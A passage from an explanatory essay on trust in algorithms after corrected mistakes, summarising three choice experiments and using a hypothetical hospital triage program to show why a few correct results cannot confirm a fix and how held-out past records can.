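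In the first study, 302 people read about an algorithm and a human who did the same task, and chose between them. When neither had made a mistake, 28% chose the algorithm. When the algorithm had made a mistake and corrected it, 33% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the human had made the same mistake and corrected it, 56% chose the algorithm. People apparently held a corrected mistake against the human but not against the algorithm.

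In a second experiment, with 761 people and six different settings, participants were more likely to choose an algorithm that had corrected a mistake than one that hadn't made any. That preference is hard to justify if the two are otherwise the same, although a correction does show that someone or something checks the results.

Neither experiment included an uncorrected mistake, so they can't show how much the correction helped. The third experiment included one. Its 476 participants predicted the incomes of ten Americans, earned a bonus for accuracy, and chose between their own predictions and an algorithm's. Those who had seen both themselves and the algorithm make errors avoided the algorithm, but those who had seen both learn from their errors did not. The algorithm was more accurate than the participants in every condition, so the trust restored here was warranted.

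People using a system often can't tell whether a correction has worked. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 patients have nausea or back pain but no chest pain, and the triage software misjudges half of them. The company says it has fixed the problem. Over the next 100 patients, the software makes hardly any mistakes, and the nurses start to relax.

Only about four of those 100 patients belong to the group affected by the fault. If the company had fixed nothing, the software would still have a one in 16 chance of getting all four right. The other 96 patients, who have problems such as broken wrists and sore throats, don't test whether the fault was fixed. After 250 patients, the nurses would have seen about ten relevant cases, and the chance of uncorrected software getting all ten right would be about one in 1,000. But the nurses would know whether the software was right only if someone followed up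 those patients and found out what had been wrong with them.

The hospital could get an answer sooner by running the old and new versions on records of past patients whose diagnoses it knows. If the old version is wrong about 20 of 40 such patients and the new one about four, the nurses have good reason to trust the new version more with this group. The records must not be the ones the company used to make the correction, because software can do well on cases it learned from and still fail on new ones. The hospital should also test the new version on other patients, in case it now sends everyone with a sore back straight to a doctor.

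Sun and Cryder measured whom or what people chose, so their results don't show whether a correction reduces blame. A correction could increase blame. If the company corrects its software within a week of the heart attack, the woman's family may conclude that the company could have done so before she arrived.
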